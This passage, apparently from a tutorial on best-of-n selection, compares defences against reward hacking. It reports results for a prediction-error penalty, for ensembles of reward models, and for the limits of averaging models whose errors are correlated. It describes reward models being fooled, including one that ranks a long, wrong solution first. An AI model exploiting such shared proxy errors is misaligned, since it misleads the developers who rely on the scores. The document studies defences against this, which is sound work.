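The second network has learned to predict the inner layer only for typical responses, so a large prediction error suggests that a candidate is unusual. The reward model's scores are probably less reliable for unusual candidates too.

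Yu and colleagues sampled up to 512 responses per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and scored them with OASST, an old reward model. They trained the second network on GSM8K prompts only. Each cell in the table gives the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
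| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution almost removed the decline in accuracy at large n and raised peak accuracy by about 3 percentage points. The paper describes the improvement with n as monotonic, although accuracy fell by 1.5 points from its peak. On the two harder tests, the penalty worked better alone than with the reward model. On BIG-Bench Hard, the reward model was so misleading that ignoring its scores worked best.

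In one example, the reward model gave its highest score among 1,000 responses to a long, wrong solution that lacked the required answer format. The penalty moved that solution down to 996th place. On another problem, it moved a short, correct solution in the right format from 976th place to first. Some of the gain may therefore come from favoring the usual format, which a simple program could also check.

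The penalty can't catch a mistake that the base model makes often. Candidate C in the train question is ordinary friendly text, so it would probably get a small penalty, while a correct but unusual solution could get a large one. Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats best-of-n in a simplified linear setting, but their proof assumes that the scorer makes errors only on atypical features of responses.

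Caution requires two more network passes per candidate, which can run at the same time as the reward model's. The researchers estimate that the penalty takes about as much compute as the score. Training the second network requires prompts and sampled responses but no human labels, though choosing the penalty's weight requires true rewards, in this case answer keys. The weight runs from 0 (the reward model alone) to 1 (the penalty alone), and raising it from 0.2 to 0.8 increased accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 from 72.5% to 81.0%.

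Larger second networks predicted the reward model's inner layer better but made selection with caution slightly less accurate, probably because they also learned to predict that layer for unusual responses. Training the second network to predict a target with random weights instead worked much worse, with at most 74.9% accuracy at n = 512.

### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, a response that fools one of them may not fool the others. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues trained groups of five and combined their scores in three ways:

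- the average
- the lowest of the five scores
- the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance of the scores

In the train question, Scorer 1 gave the correct answer, A, 2.1 and the friendly wrong answer, C, 0.9. Scorer 2 gave A 1.2 and C 1.9. A wins on average, by 1.65 to 1.4. If Scorer 2 had given C 3.9 instead, C would win on average, by 2.4 to 1.65. A would still win if we compared each answer's lowest score, by 1.2 to 0.9, or if we subtracted half the variance from each average, by 1.55 to 1.28.

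Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters, proxies with 44 million, and up to 12,500 candidates. At the largest n, all three ways of combining proxies (the average score, the lowest score and the variance penalty) improved the gold score by about 30% over the average single proxy. The improvement was about 75% when the researchers had flipped a quarter of the training labels. With correct labels, none of the combinations led to a decline in the gold score as n grew. With flipped labels, only averaging did. Part of the improvement arises because the single proxies were already past their peak, so a developer who stopped at the best n for a single proxy would gain less.

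Using five reward models means training five models and scoring each response five times. Coste and colleagues consider the added computation fairly small because all five start from the same pretrained model. Yu and colleagues object that training even one good reward model takes a lot of computation. Averaging the five scores or taking the lowest needs no tuning, so a developer can do either without true rewards. A developer who penalizes variance must choose the penalty's weight. Coste and colleagues found that a weight of 0.5 gave the best gold score, though many other values also worked well.

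In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) combine reward models that are language models by taking a weighted sum of their log-probabilities. They report that calibrating the weights makes selection more robust to reward hacking.

### Errors that averaging leaves in place

The five reward models that Coste and colleagues combined shared their training data and starting model and differed only in the random numbers used in training, so they probably share many errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) analyses how much such sharing limits the benefit of averaging. The formula for how many independent votes a panel of judges is worth also applies to reward models, and averaging divides the variance of the error by that number. Five models with independent errors reduce the variance by 80%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5,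 the five are worth only 1.7 independent models and reduce the variance by 40%. At that correlation, no number of models can reduce it by more than half.

Combining models has an even smaller effect on selection. For light-tailed errors, Afrin and Shihab prove that the selected response is on average at most 2√(2v·log n) worse than the best candidate, where v measures the spread of the combined error. If v matches the variance above, five models with a correlation of 0.5 lower this limit by 23% compared with a single model, and infinitely many would lower it by only 29%. The limit still rises with n, though more slowly than for a single model.

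Disagreement between the models is a poor warning sign, because errors they share don't make them disagree. The table compares disagreement with the variance of the combined error for five models, both as multiples of a single model's error variance.

| Correlation between errors | Average disagreement | Variance of the combined error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

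The five models' scores are closest together when their average is least reliable. A variance penalty therefore penalizes responses that only one model overrates, but not those that all five overrate. Taking the lowest of the five scores has the same weakness.

Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Afrin and Shihab, found that an ensemble of reward models could still be exploited through failures that all its models shared. Ensembles worked better when their models already differed before reward training than when they diverged only during it. A developer can therefore expect more from a few reward models trained from different starting models than from many trained from the same one.

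Analysing the scores alone can't reveal an error that all the reward models share. If every model scores C higher than A, C may be the better answer, or all the models may overrate it, and the scores would be the same in both cases. Finding out which is true requires an outside measure of quality, such as human judgements or a program that checks the answer.

When a developer estimates the models' errors by subtracting an outside measure from their scores, the measure's own random mistakes appear in every estimate and look like an error the models share. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures solve this problem if their mistakes are independent. The developer estimates the models' errors once with each measure and keeps only the variation common to both sets of estimates. An exact test of the answer and a separate judge make a better pair than two closely related language models,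 which may well make the same mistakes.
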